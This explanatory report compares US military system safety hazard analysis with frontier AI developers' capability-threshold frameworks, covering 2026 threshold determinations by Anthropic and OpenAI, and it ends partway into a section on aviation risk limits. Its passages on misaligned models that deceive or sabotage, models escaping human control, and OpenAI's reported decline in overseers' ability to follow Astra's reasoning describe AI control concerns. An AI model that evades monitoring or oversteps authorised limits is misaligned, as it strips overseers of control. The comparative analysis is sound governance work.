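# Frontier AI Risk Frameworks Compared with System Safety Hazard Analysis

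## How system safety rates a hazard

Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, decide how strongly to protect each one based on what it can do. Their published policies (frontier AI frameworks) call for stronger protection once a model reaches a described level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold. Engineers in defence and other safety-critical industries instead list the ways a system could cause harm and rate each by how bad and how likely the harm would be. The two methods can lead to different decisions about the same model, since a very capable model that few people can use may pose little danger, while a weaker one that controls hospital equipment may pose a lot.

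The hazard-by-hazard method is called system safety. The US Department of Defense sets out its rules for the method in *System Safety* (2012), which engineers usually cite as MIL-STD-882E. Engineers who follow the standard aim for acceptable risk rather than absolute safety, from a system's design to its disposal, within the limits of performance, time and cost.

### Hazard, mishap and risk

A hazard is a real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap, which is an unplanned event that causes death, injury, illness, or damage to property or the environment. Petrol vapour in a ship's hold is a hazard, and an explosion of that vapour is a mishap. Severity is the size of the mishap's possible consequences, probability is the likelihood that the mishap happens, and risk is the combination of the two. Probability doesn't measure how often the hazard is present, so an explosion may be very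 unlikely even if the hold contains vapour every day.

These definitions are fairly recent. Rodriguez (2012) noted in *MIL-STD-882E*, a conference briefing on the new edition, that the previous edition, 882D, defined neither severity nor probability. The drafters also added the word "unplanned" to the definition of a hazard, to stress that mishaps are typically not planned. The word fits AI awkwardly, because much of the concern about AI is that people will deliberately use a model to do harm.

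Remaining risk, which many documents call residual risk, is the risk left once safeguards are in place. 882E deliberately dropped the older term "residual mishap risk". Residual risk as 882D defined it had to be accepted only once, but since March 2007 defence policy has required an official to accept the risk before any person or equipment is exposed to a known hazard. That can happen several times in a system's life, such as at a first test, at a demonstration and at delivery to the field. Rodriguez explained that the older term also encouraged programs to treat hazards as "closed" and stop looking for ways to reduce the risk further.

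Programs now keep three figures for each hazard. Initial risk is the first assessment, and it stays fixed as a baseline. Target risk is the level the program manager plans to reach. Event risk is the risk of a particular configuration during a specific test or fielding.

### The edition in force

The edition in force in December 2026 is MIL-STD-882E of 11 May 2012, as amended by Change 1 of 27 September 2023. GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), a catalogue entry, lists the amended text as active and traces the standard back to July 1969. On 1 May 2026, the Department of the Air Force (2026) issued safety rules for its Arnold Engineering Development Complex, a test centre, still based on 882E with Change 1.

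Change 1 came out of a Pentagon plan to reduce harm to civilians. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) reports that it defined civilian harm, added civilian-harm requirements to those a program must identify, made the contractual language in one paragraph firmer, and updated references to the department's acquisition instructions. Hales lists no changes to the severity and probability tables or the risk matrix.

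The Department of Defense plans a successor to MIL-STD-882E but has not published one. DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported in *MIL-STD-882E* that a technical group had found 62 gaps in the standard by October 2024. If the department's standards council agreed, the Air Force was to draft an 882F in stages, with an 882G to follow. On its web page *System Safety Engineering*, the department calls it imperative to develop the discipline further as autonomous systems and artificial intelligence spread. Meanwhile, its engineers have little choice about which method to use. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)*, summarised a defence instruction under which the lead systems engineer on a program applies 882E to hazards that arise from the system.

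Before deciding on a revision, the department's working group looked for an industry standard to adopt instead, because federal law prefers industry standards where they are practical. The group identified 31 candidates, fully evaluated one, and rejected that one too. According to Hales, it had no mandatory risk matrix, too little on tracking hazards, and no requirement that someone approve a risk before people were exposed to it. These reasons are a fair guide to what the department considers the core of the method.

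### Planning the work and finding the hazards

The system safety process has eight elements. A team usually works through them in order and returns to earlier ones as needed. Gill (2012) observed in *MIL-STD-882E* that the standard kept the fundamentals of 882D unchanged and added detail.

Element one is to document the approach. The program manager (a government official) and the contractor write down how hazard work fits into the rest of the engineering, which safety requirements apply to the system, how officials will formally accept risks, and how the program will track hazards. They do this before anyone lists a hazard, so the rules for accepting risks are set before anyone wants a particular risk accepted without proper scrutiny.

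In element two, the team identifies and documents the hazards. It examines hardware, software, the interfaces between people and machines, and the conditions of use. It draws on accident records, health data and lessons from similar systems, and considers effects on both the crew and the public. The Department of Defense defines a system to include facilities, personnel, data and services. By that definition, an AI model is one component of a system that also includes its users, the tools it can operate and the safeguards around it.

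### Rating severity and probability

In element three, the analyst assesses and documents each risk. They first choose one of four severity categories. Meeting any one of a category's criteria is enough to qualify for it.

| Severity category | Injury or illness | Monetary loss | Environmental damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more | Significant, irreversible |
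| 2 Critical | Permanent partial disability, or harm that may put three or more people in hospital | $1 million to under $10 million | Significant, reversible |
| 3 Marginal | One or more lost work days | $100,000 to under $1 million | Moderate, reversible |
| 4 Negligible | No lost work day | Under $100,000 | Minimal |

Severity depends on what the mishap *could* result in, so a fire that usually only singes a workbench still counts as catastrophic if it could kill someone. The top category has no upper limit, so one death and ten thousand deaths both fall in category 1, as do a $10 million loss and a $10 billion one. The money limits are conventions, and Rodriguez noted that the drafters raised them in 2012 to suit the size of current programs.

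The standard has six probability levels. Its mandatory part defines them in words and gives a number only for improbable, which generally means less than one in a million. The other figures in the table below are examples from an appendix.

| Probability level | Over the life of one item | Across a fleet | Numerical guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Frequent | Likely to happen often | Happens continuously | 1 in 10 or more |
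| B Probable | Will happen several times | Will happen frequently | 1 in 100 to under 1 in 10 |
| C Occasional | Likely to happen at some time | Will happen several times | 1 in 1,000 to under 1 in 100 |
| D Remote | Unlikely but possible | Unlikely, but reasonable to expect | 1 in 1,000,000 to under 1 in 1,000 |
| E Improbable | So unlikely that one can assume it will not happen | Unlikely but possible | Under 1 in 1,000,000 |
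| F Eliminated | Cannot happen | Cannot happen | None |

The Department of Defense generally prefers real frequency data where a program has them, and treats the verbal descriptions as necessary and appropriate where it does not. A program must also write down whatever numerical definitions it uses. (Software gets separate treatment, because past data cannot supply its probability of failure.)

Each number in the last column is the actual or expected number of mishaps divided by a measure of exposure, such as flight hours, missile firings, miles driven, years of service or the life of one item. The choice of exposure can decide the rating. For example, if an aircraft type has two engine fires in 400,000 flight hours, the probability per flight hour is 2 ÷ 400,000, or 5 in a million, which is rated remote. If each aircraft flies 4,000 hours in its life, the probability per aircraft life is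 4,000 times larger, or 2 in 100, so the same fires are rated probable, two levels higher. The Department of the Air Force therefore tells analysts at Arnold that a probability is meaningless without a stated exposure period, and requires them to state one for every hazard.

A hazard's risk assessment code combines its severity category and probability level. For example, a catastrophic mishap with remote probability has the code 1D. The matrix assigns each code one of four risk levels.

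| Probability | 1 Catastrophic | 2 Critical | 3 Marginal | 4 Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| B Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| C Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| D Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| E Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| F Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated |

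The Low risk rating appears only in the column for negligible severity. A hazard that could kill someone is rated at least Medium, however small its probability, unless the designers remove it.

Programs may adapt the tables with formal approval if they derive their version from the standard ones. Arnold has done this with a local matrix that has three levels instead of four. It treats the standard's Serious level as Medium and combines the standard's Medium and Low levels into Low. One office may therefore report a hazard as Serious while another in the same department reports it as Medium, so a rating means little unless the reader knows which matrix was used.

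### Choosing safeguards

For element four, the team lists possible safeguards, estimates how much each would lower the risk, and documents both. It has to consider them in a fixed order of preference, from most to least effective. A fuel-burning heater in a crew tent, which can fill the tent with carbon monoxide, shows how the order works:

1. Eliminate the hazard by choosing a different design. An electric heater produces no carbon monoxide.
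2. Alter the design to lower the severity or probability. A cleaner burner produces less of the gas.
3. Add an engineered feature or device. A sensor shuts the heater off when the gas builds up.
4. Add a warning. An alarm wakes the crew.
5. Rely on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. A placard tells the crew to keep a vent open.

Safeguards lower on the list depend more on somebody noticing and doing the right thing. A program should avoid relying on the fifth kind alone for catastrophic and critical hazards. Training, warnings and protective equipment cannot move a hazard to level F, which the Department of Defense reserves for eliminated hazards.

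The Air Force's rules for Arnold put the rate of human error in safety-critical work between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. So where a major safeguard depends on a person, the analyst may not rate the mishap as less likely than level C. The Department of the Air Force also limits how much any safeguard can lower a rating. A safeguard usually lowers probability if it acts on the cause and severity if it acts on the effect. Analysts can usually lower severity by only one category and must explain any larger reduction. They must also rate harm to people, equipment and the environment separately, because a safeguard that protects one may not protect another.

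Element five is to reduce the risk. The team weighs the cost, feasibility and effectiveness of the candidate safeguards, implements those it chooses, and presents each hazard's status at the program's technical reviews. Element six is to verify that the safeguards are in place and validate that they work. The evidence can come from analysis, testing, demonstration or inspection.

### Accepting the risk and keeping the record

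The seventh element is risk acceptance. Before people, equipment or the environment are exposed to a known hazard, an official must formally accept the risk, and a higher rating in the matrix requires a more senior official. For Serious and High risks, a representative of the users must also concur. The standard defines acceptable risk almost circularly, as whatever risk the appropriate authority is willing to accept without further safeguards. No cell of the matrix is forbidden, so a program may proceed with a High risk if someone with enough authority accepts it.

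Element eight is to manage the risk for the rest of the system's life. New users, new missions, software changes and accident reports can show that a hazard is worse than the team thought, or reveal one that it missed. The program then rates the hazard again, and an official accepts the risk again.

The hazard tracking record holds all this together. The Department of Defense requires every program to keep one, open to both contractor and government. At a minimum, the record for each hazard contains:

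- the hazard and the mishap it could lead to
- the initial, target and event risks
- the safeguards the team considered, and the ones it chose
- the evidence that the chosen safeguards reduced the risk
- the hazard's current status
- each acceptance of the risk

A contract can call for a fuller version of the record, which adds the hazard's causes and effects, the people acting on it and a running log. The record keeps rejected safeguards alongside the chosen ones, so a later reader can see which stronger measures the program decided against.

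### A battery fire on a drone

Suppose an agency flies 1,000 survey drones on lithium-polymer batteries and charges the batteries in a room where people work. The hazard is a battery that can overheat and ignite, and the mishap is a fire in the charging room. Most such fires would ruin only a bench and one or two drones, but one could kill someone, so the severity category is 1.

The agency measures probability over the service life of one drone. Records from similar fleets show five fires per 1,000 drone lives, which is level C, or occasional. This also fits the fleet description of an occasional mishap as one that will occur several times, since 1,000 drones would have about five fires. The initial code is 1C, a High risk. If the agency counted only the equipment, with losses under $100,000, the same fire would be 4C, a Low risk.

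The agency then works down the order of preference. Powering the drones through a cable from the ground would eliminate the hazard by removing the battery, but the drones could not survey anything beyond the cable's reach. A less volatile type of cell is heavier and would shorten flights too much. The agency settles on an engineered device, a charger that cuts the current when a battery gets too hot, and adds a smoke alarm. It also adopts ordinary handling rules like those in *Fire Safety*, a guide for drone operators. Operators must let a battery cool after a flight before charging it, keep it away from metal objects that could short it, and carry it in a container that protects it from crushing and punctures.

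In tests, the new charger prevents nine in ten fires. If the tests match failures in the field, the probability falls from 5 in 1,000 to 5 in 10,000, which is level D. The agency claims no further risk reduction from the alarm or the handling rules. The code after safeguards is 1D, a Serious risk. If the agency had relied on the handling rules alone, Arnold's limit on human action would have kept the code at 1C.

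| Field in the tracking record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Lithium-polymer battery that can overheat and ignite |
| Mishap | Fire in an occupied charging room |
| Causes | Charging while hot, short circuit, physical damage |
| Exposure | Service life of one drone; fleet of 1,000 |
| Initial risk | 1C, High |
| Event risk, first field trial with old chargers | 1C, High |
| Target risk | 1D, Serious |
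| Safeguards considered and rejected | Power by cable (range); less volatile cells (flight time) |
| Safeguards chosen | Charger with temperature cut-off, smoke alarm, handling rules |
| Verification | Inspection of installed chargers; tests with overheated and damaged batteries |
| Acceptances | 1C for the trial, 1D for full use; user representative concurred in both |
| Status | Open |

The probability level changed, and so did the risk level, but the severity category stayed the same because a fire that gets past the charger can still kill whoever is in the room. The hazard also remains, because the drones still carry the same batteries. The expected number of fires across the agency's fleet is still about 0.5, so the chance of at least one fire is even or a little less.

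Further work on the charger would not change the code until it cut the probability by another factor of more than 500, which would bring the code to 1E. A second device that stopped nine in ten of the remaining fires would lower the probability to 5 in 100,000, but the code would still be 1D because level D runs from 1 in 1,000 down to 1 in a million. Such wide bands are a known fault of risk matrices. The agency would do better to move the chargers to a detached shed where nobody works. That would reduce the severity, and with the usual limit of one category, the code would become 2D, a Medium risk.

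The entry stays open in any case. If the agency changes its battery supplier, or two drones burn in one year, the analysts must rate the hazard again, and an official must accept the new rating before the agency can rely on it.

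## The developers' case for capability thresholds

The drone agency could rate its battery hazard because similar fleets had already caught fire. AI developers have no such record of catastrophes, so they begin with what a model can do, which they can examine before release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a frontier AI framework on this basis.

### From a route to harm to a decision

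The three companies use different vocabularies for much the same procedure. Applied to biological weapons, it runs as follows:

1. The developer describes a route to severe harm. For example, a small group wants to spread a dangerous pathogen but doesn't know how to produce one, and a chatbot makes up for the missing skill.
2. The developer sets a capability threshold by describing how much help a model would have to give before that route became realistic.
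3. Staff and outside experts test the model. They may set it specialist questions and long tasks, or compare people who work with the model against people who work without it.
4. The developer matches safeguards to the result. A model well below the threshold gets the ordinary ones. A model at or near it needs stronger filters, tighter access and better protection of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy and run).
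5. Executives decide whether to continue training, release the model, restrict it or hold it back.

Most of these steps have a counterpart in system safety. A route to harm roughly corresponds to a hazard and the mishap it can cause, and, as in system safety, developers choose safeguards before anyone decides to go ahead. But in the developers' frameworks no analyst assigns a probability level, and the capability threshold largely replaces the risk matrix.

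The whole procedure depends on the tests, and they tend to underestimate what a model can do. A model may fail a test only because the testers didn't elicit its full ability. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company thought it unlikely that the results were far too low, and its policy from then on was to put as much effort into testing as it would expect from a real attacker.

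A model can also cross a threshold between rounds of tests. Anthropic's first policy called for a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. The company dropped the fixed figure in 2024 because it could not confidently predict how large the margin should be.

### Anthropic's four thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, which took effect on 8 July 2026, sets four thresholds. For each one, the company lists what it plans to do on its own and what it thinks every frontier developer should be able to show.

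| Threshold | What brings an AI system to it | Anthropic's own plan | Recommended standard for the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-novel chemical or biological weapons | It can significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use a weapon with catastrophic potential | Keep or improve present protections: filters, vetted access, attack testing, threat monitoring, weight security | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
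| Novel chemical or biological weapons | It can stand in for the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | Extend protections at least as strong to more uses; advise policymakers on detection and response | The same kind of argument, covering well-resourced attackers |
| Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings | People rely on it heavily, it has wide access to sensitive assets, and it has some ability to act alone and deceive | Report on capabilities, tendencies, monitoring and overall risk | A strong argument that it won't carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely |
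| Automated research | It can replace, or dramatically speed up, large top-tier research teams in fields such as weapons, energy or AI | Security research, full logging of AI development, alignment tests, external review | Strong arguments covering users, thieves, insiders and the models themselves |

The two weapons thresholds describe the people involved fairly specifically. "Basic technical training" means something like an undergraduate science degree. The well-funded team in the second row has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programs, but it lacks the experts, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred worldwide. The weapon could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. Anthropic also compares a model's help with what people could do in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Without that baseline, a new model could stay under the threshold merely because last year's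 model already gave the same help.

For misaligned systems, meaning ones that pursue goals their developers didn't intend, the threshold depends on where a model is used as well as what it can do. The same model could fall below the threshold as a consumer chatbot and above it inside an AI company, where it might influence how its successors are trained. Anthropic's approach here is close to that of defence engineers, who rate a system in its setting. Much of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the risk is low, a case that rests on eight separate claims.

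Anthropic would reach its automated-research threshold if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI doubled the pace of AI progress. Anthropic defines doubling as achieving in one year what would take two years at the baseline rate. Suppose compute and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Two normal years would bring a gain of 9 × 9 = 81, so doubling the pace would require an 81-fold gain in one year. Doubling the number of researchers, or their productivity, would not necessarily produce such a gain.

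Progress must be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and twice the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation explains a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to lead to still faster progress.

The July revision clarifies that Anthropic would not count the threshold as met if progress would otherwise have slowed to half its old rate and AI tools merely restored the old rate. AI would have doubled the pace compared with what would have happened without it, but nothing would suggest that progress was self-reinforcing. Anthropic wants the threshold to identify the start of dramatic self-improvement, which it acknowledges has been hard to define.

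### From fixed levels to strong arguments

Anthropic's first policy, of September 2023, sorted models and safeguards together into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. A model that reached a level had to have the safeguards listed for that level. Version 2.0, a year later, kept ASLs only as names for groups of safeguards and attached them to separate capability thresholds. It also dropped tests specified in advance. Anthropic had found that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one, so it asked its staff to make a positive case that a model was still far from a threshold.

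Anthropic also dropped or loosened other fixed commitments. Its first policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and adapt without human help as a trigger for stronger safeguards. The company later decided that the ability, at the level it had described, didn't warrant them, and turned the trigger into a checkpoint for further testing. In March 2025 it stopped promising to define the tests for the next safety level before its models reached the current one. Two months later it decided that its ASL-3 security didn't have to stop any sophisticated insiders, whereas earlier it had excluded only highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Some of the changes added protection, including a new threshold for AI research in 2024, but overall they replaced rules with judgement.

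Anthropic (2026) announced the largest change, version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. For future capability levels, the company no longer lists the controls it must have, and instead specifies what a developer would have to argue, and about whom. A developer whose model can help amateurs make weapons must argue strongly that neither ordinary access nor stolen weights will make a catastrophe significantly more likely, but it can choose how to achieve this. Anthropic's reason is that lists of controls had proved too rigid for dangers nobody had yet seen. The company still uses the name ASL-3 for protections already in place, which have had failures. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, noted that the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in its filters in August.

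Anthropic admits the weakness of the new standard, which is that developers may disagree about what makes an argument strong. Its own first attempt showed the problem. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on automated research. Anthropic had argued that the risk was very low, partly on the basis of a staff survey. METR found that the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the chance that AI could greatly speed up research before it replaced the researchers. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. Anthropic had therefore argued poorly for a conclusion that was probably right, and few outsiders could have established this without METR's access.

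Anthropic's earlier policy had what Semafor called a binary trigger, under which the company would stop training a model that reached a threshold unless it could be certain of safety. Version 3.0 instead separates plans that Anthropic expects to carry out whatever its competitors do from recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. GovAI, an AI governance research centre, said the remaining commitments include the promise to keep at least ASL-3 protections at both weapons thresholds.

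Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem, because the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If a careful company stopped and the others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research on the newest models. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. The argument holds only if rivals would take the careful company's place, and if stopping wouldn't persuade any of them or their governments to slow down.

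Anthropic retained some conditional commitments. It will delay development if it has, or will soon have, a model past the automated-research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The delay would last until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match their safety or wait until it can. In practice, a company rarely knows that much about its rivals. Anthropic also stated in April 2026 that it remains free to pause in any other circumstances, so those pauses are at its discretion.

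### OpenAI's levels and Google DeepMind's

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 under version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*, according to *Path to Astra* (2026), a Korean developer forum's account of the announcement. That version, from April 2025, counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. The top severity category in MIL-STD-882E starts at one death or $10 million in losses. A mishap that a defence program must treat as catastrophic may therefore be far too small for OpenAI's framework to cover. Anthropic's idea of a catastrophe is larger still, covering threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems.

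OpenAI tracks model capabilities in biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, with two levels in each. A model rated High could increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. A model rated Critical could create new routes to severe harm. OpenAI also needs safeguards while developing such a model, because it may be dangerous inside the company, or in the hands of someone who steals it, before its release.

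Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The levels in the third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) cover weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, machine-learning research, and forms of reasoning that could help a model escape human control. The company runs early-warning tests with an alert threshold below each level, so that it has time to prepare. When a model reaches a level, staff review a safety case (a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe) before external release. For the machine-learning research levels, they also review one before large-scale use within Google.

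The three companies draw the line for automated research in quite different places.

| Developer | Faster progress | Replacement of researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Double the fastest earlier pace, plausibly because of AI | Models can replace all its research scientists and engineers |
| OpenAI (Critical) | A model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | A research agent that outperforms human scientists |
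| Google DeepMind | Progress substantially faster than historical rates because of AI | Models can replace any Google team that works on improving AI |

A laboratory that had exactly doubled its pace might meet Anthropic's threshold and Google DeepMind's but would fall well short of OpenAI's. When one company reports a crossing and another doesn't, the reason may be that they define their thresholds differently. In autumn 2026, FutureSearch, a forecasting company, noted that the model card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon listed both research levels as not reached.

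### Why developers start from capability

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, made the case for capability thresholds in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The paper starts from the lack of an accident record. An analyst working under 882E can estimate a mishap rate by dividing past mishaps by some measure of exposure. There have been no AI catastrophes to count, and a short record without one is weak evidence that the rate is low. After four years of wide chatbot use without a catastrophe, the usual 95 per cent upper confidence bound would still be 3 ÷ 4, or 0.75 catastrophes a year. That calculation also assumes a constant rate, although the models improve every few months.

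Developers can measure a model's capabilities directly, before anyone outside the company has used it. They can repeat the tests on the next model and let outsiders check them. A low score is especially useful because if a model really can't help anyone make a weapon, its developer doesn't need to know how many users want one, how determined they are, or how well the filters work.

The Forum's other main argument is that a capability threshold gives a company an earlier signal than evidence of actual harm would. Good filters, a system for vetting users and strong protection for weights take months to build. A company that waited for evidence of harm would start building them after the harm had begun, and it could never recall weights that a thief had copied. Setting a threshold also fixes the rule before the company has a finished product that it badly wants to sell. For the same reason,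 defence programs settle how they will accept risks before they list hazards.

This argument is strongest when models are clearly below the threshold. Above it, a test result is a reason for stronger safeguards but does not measure how much risk those safeguards remove. Near the threshold, the developer depends on tests that can still distinguish safe models from dangerous ones, and tests lose this ability as models improve. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI research threshold then in force, but wrote that crossing it was becoming harder to rule out and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. By August, models scored so well on its best task-based tests for automated research that the results no longer distinguished between them.

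### Anthropic's automated-research threshold

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in an amended share prospectus that it had met the automated-research threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, that it did not think the model met the threshold, but was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it observes.

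The evidence had been close to the threshold since the summer. In its August Risk Report, which covered models up to 15 July, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just under two in an unredacted version. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR had access to that version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

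METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR also thought it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by then, although most of the researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. METR treated the level of risk and the crossing of the threshold as separate questions. It called the threshold an early warning, so crossing it need not mean that the danger is already large.

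METR published a broader study on the same day, after its team had spent 11 weeks on internal performance data, computing and staffing figures, and staff surveys, and had interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the researchers analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when they included other companies' models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's overall uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the pace between March 2024 and October 2025. A threshold of two is in the middle of that range, so reasonable people could disagree about whether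 Anthropic had crossed it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thought that it had, though she works at METR, she had no part in the study and had not seen the unredacted report.

Outsiders can't settle the matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. According to Zinner, the redacted material included forecasts for future models, the kind of evidence Anthropic based its determination on five days later. Anthropic has not said which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when.

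This crossing gives the Frontier Model Forum's argument mixed support. The threshold let Anthropic act on a forecast, which matters because benchmark results appear only after the research that produced them. The company acknowledged in its prospectus of 2 November that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. But the Forum's best point, that developers can test capability before release, hardly applies, because testing a single model can't show that a company's rate of progress has doubled. The company has to estimate a trend, compare it with what would have happened without AI's help, and project it forward. Each step involves the kind of judgement that capability testing was supposed to avoid.

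Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to pause. It brought into play the company's own plan, under which Anthropic will:

- fund ambitious research into protecting its systems from the best-resourced attackers
- log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models
- examine its models' tendencies systematically, partly by studying their internal workings
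- improve its own attack testing until it finds more ways around the safeguards than the outside participants in its bug bounty programs do
- publish Risk Reports on all of this, subject to external review

Anthropic had launched its security research projects by April, seven months before the determination, so it was preparing at least one safeguard before the threshold required it. The industry recommendations for this threshold go much further and include security that could withstand some of the strongest state attackers, and controls that would stop even a chief executive from misusing the models. Anthropic has not promised to meet these recommendations on its own. Under the binary trigger it abandoned in February, it would have had to stop training until it was certain of safety.

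Even with the external review requirement, it is unclear which model, if any, triggers it. Anthropic must obtain a review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers "highly capable" models, which it defines as models that cross the automated-research threshold. In November, Anthropic determined that it had crossed the threshold as a company but doubted that its newest released model had. It wrote in the prospectus that it was still evaluating the implications and would report further. Its next Risk Report is due by mid-February 2027.

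### OpenAI's Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's crossing was the kind the Frontier Model Forum had in mind. Under version 2 of OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if, with suitable tools and no human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems given only a broad goal. Staff and outside experts can test a finished model for both abilities.

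On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra, then unreleased, met this standard. The company had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that in expert-led tests, Astra found previously unknown vulnerabilities in a web browser and in an operating system's kernel, the core program that controls the machine, and built working exploits for them. A skilled human researcher may need weeks to find one such flaw in a well-maintained browser, and about as long again to turn it into an attack.

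The rating had consequences before release. OpenAI's framework calls for halting further development of a Critical model until the company has specified adequate safeguards. According to Fadilpašić's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (2026), OpenAI paused Astra about a month before the launch because it had triggered safety protocols. The company released it with restrictions in early September. According to ITmedia NEWS's *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開 サイバー能力が初の「Critical」に* (2026), OpenAI opened the model to some organisations, limited its cyber functions to defensive use, and planned to unlock the advanced ones in stages through Daybreak, its program for defenders.

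So a Critical rating led to a pause of about a month and a controlled release, but it didn't keep the capability off the market. On 5 November, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a specialist model trained to find exploitable flaws and develop fixes for them without straying beyond the targets that a researcher has authorised. OpenAI offers access to defenders it trusts. That may well be the right decision, since defenders need to find the flaws before attackers do. But it relies on OpenAI to tell defenders from attackers and to notice when a model oversteps its limits. The second is a concern because InfoQ reported that OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) described a substantial decline in how well overseers could follow what the model was doing by reading its written reasoning.

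Besides OpenAI's own tests of Astra's conduct, the system card covers evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute evaluated Astra's alignment and how well overseers can monitor it. Those evaluations are evidence about whether the model will keep to its limits, while the Critical rating concerns what it could do if it didn't, or if an attacker were directing it.

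An outside tester could check the rating by having Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol attack the same well-protected network. If Astra broke in and Sol did not, that would support the claim that capability tests can separate one level from the next. It would be weaker evidence of how dangerous the released model is. If the testers turned the safeguards off to see the model's full ability, they would learn what an attacker could do with stolen weights or a complete bypass of the filters, but not how hard it would be to get either.

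## The case for stated risk limits and measured indicators

OpenAI and Anthropic describe what a model must be able to do before they strengthen its safeguards, but neither company gives a figure for how much risk may remain afterwards. Some researchers think a developer should start with that figure by stating its risk tolerance, the amount of risk it is prepared to bear, and then work out which test results matter and how strong the safeguards must be. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) set out this view in detail in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. Most of them work at SaferAI, a group that studies AI risk management, and civil aviation is one of the main examples they draw on.

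### Aviation's rule

In the design of large aircraft, the permitted probability of a failure falls as its consequences get worse. The US Federal Aviation Administration gives these probabilities in its guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (AC 25.1309-1B, 2024).

| Effect of the failure | Term for the permitted probability | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| None on safety | No requirement | No limit |
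| Minor | Probable | May exceed 1 in 100,000 |
| Major | Remote | Under 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Extremely remote | Under 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Extremely improbable | Under 1 in 1 billion |

A catastrophic failure would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The manufacturer must meet the limit of one in a billion and also show that no single failure, however unlikely, could have this effect.

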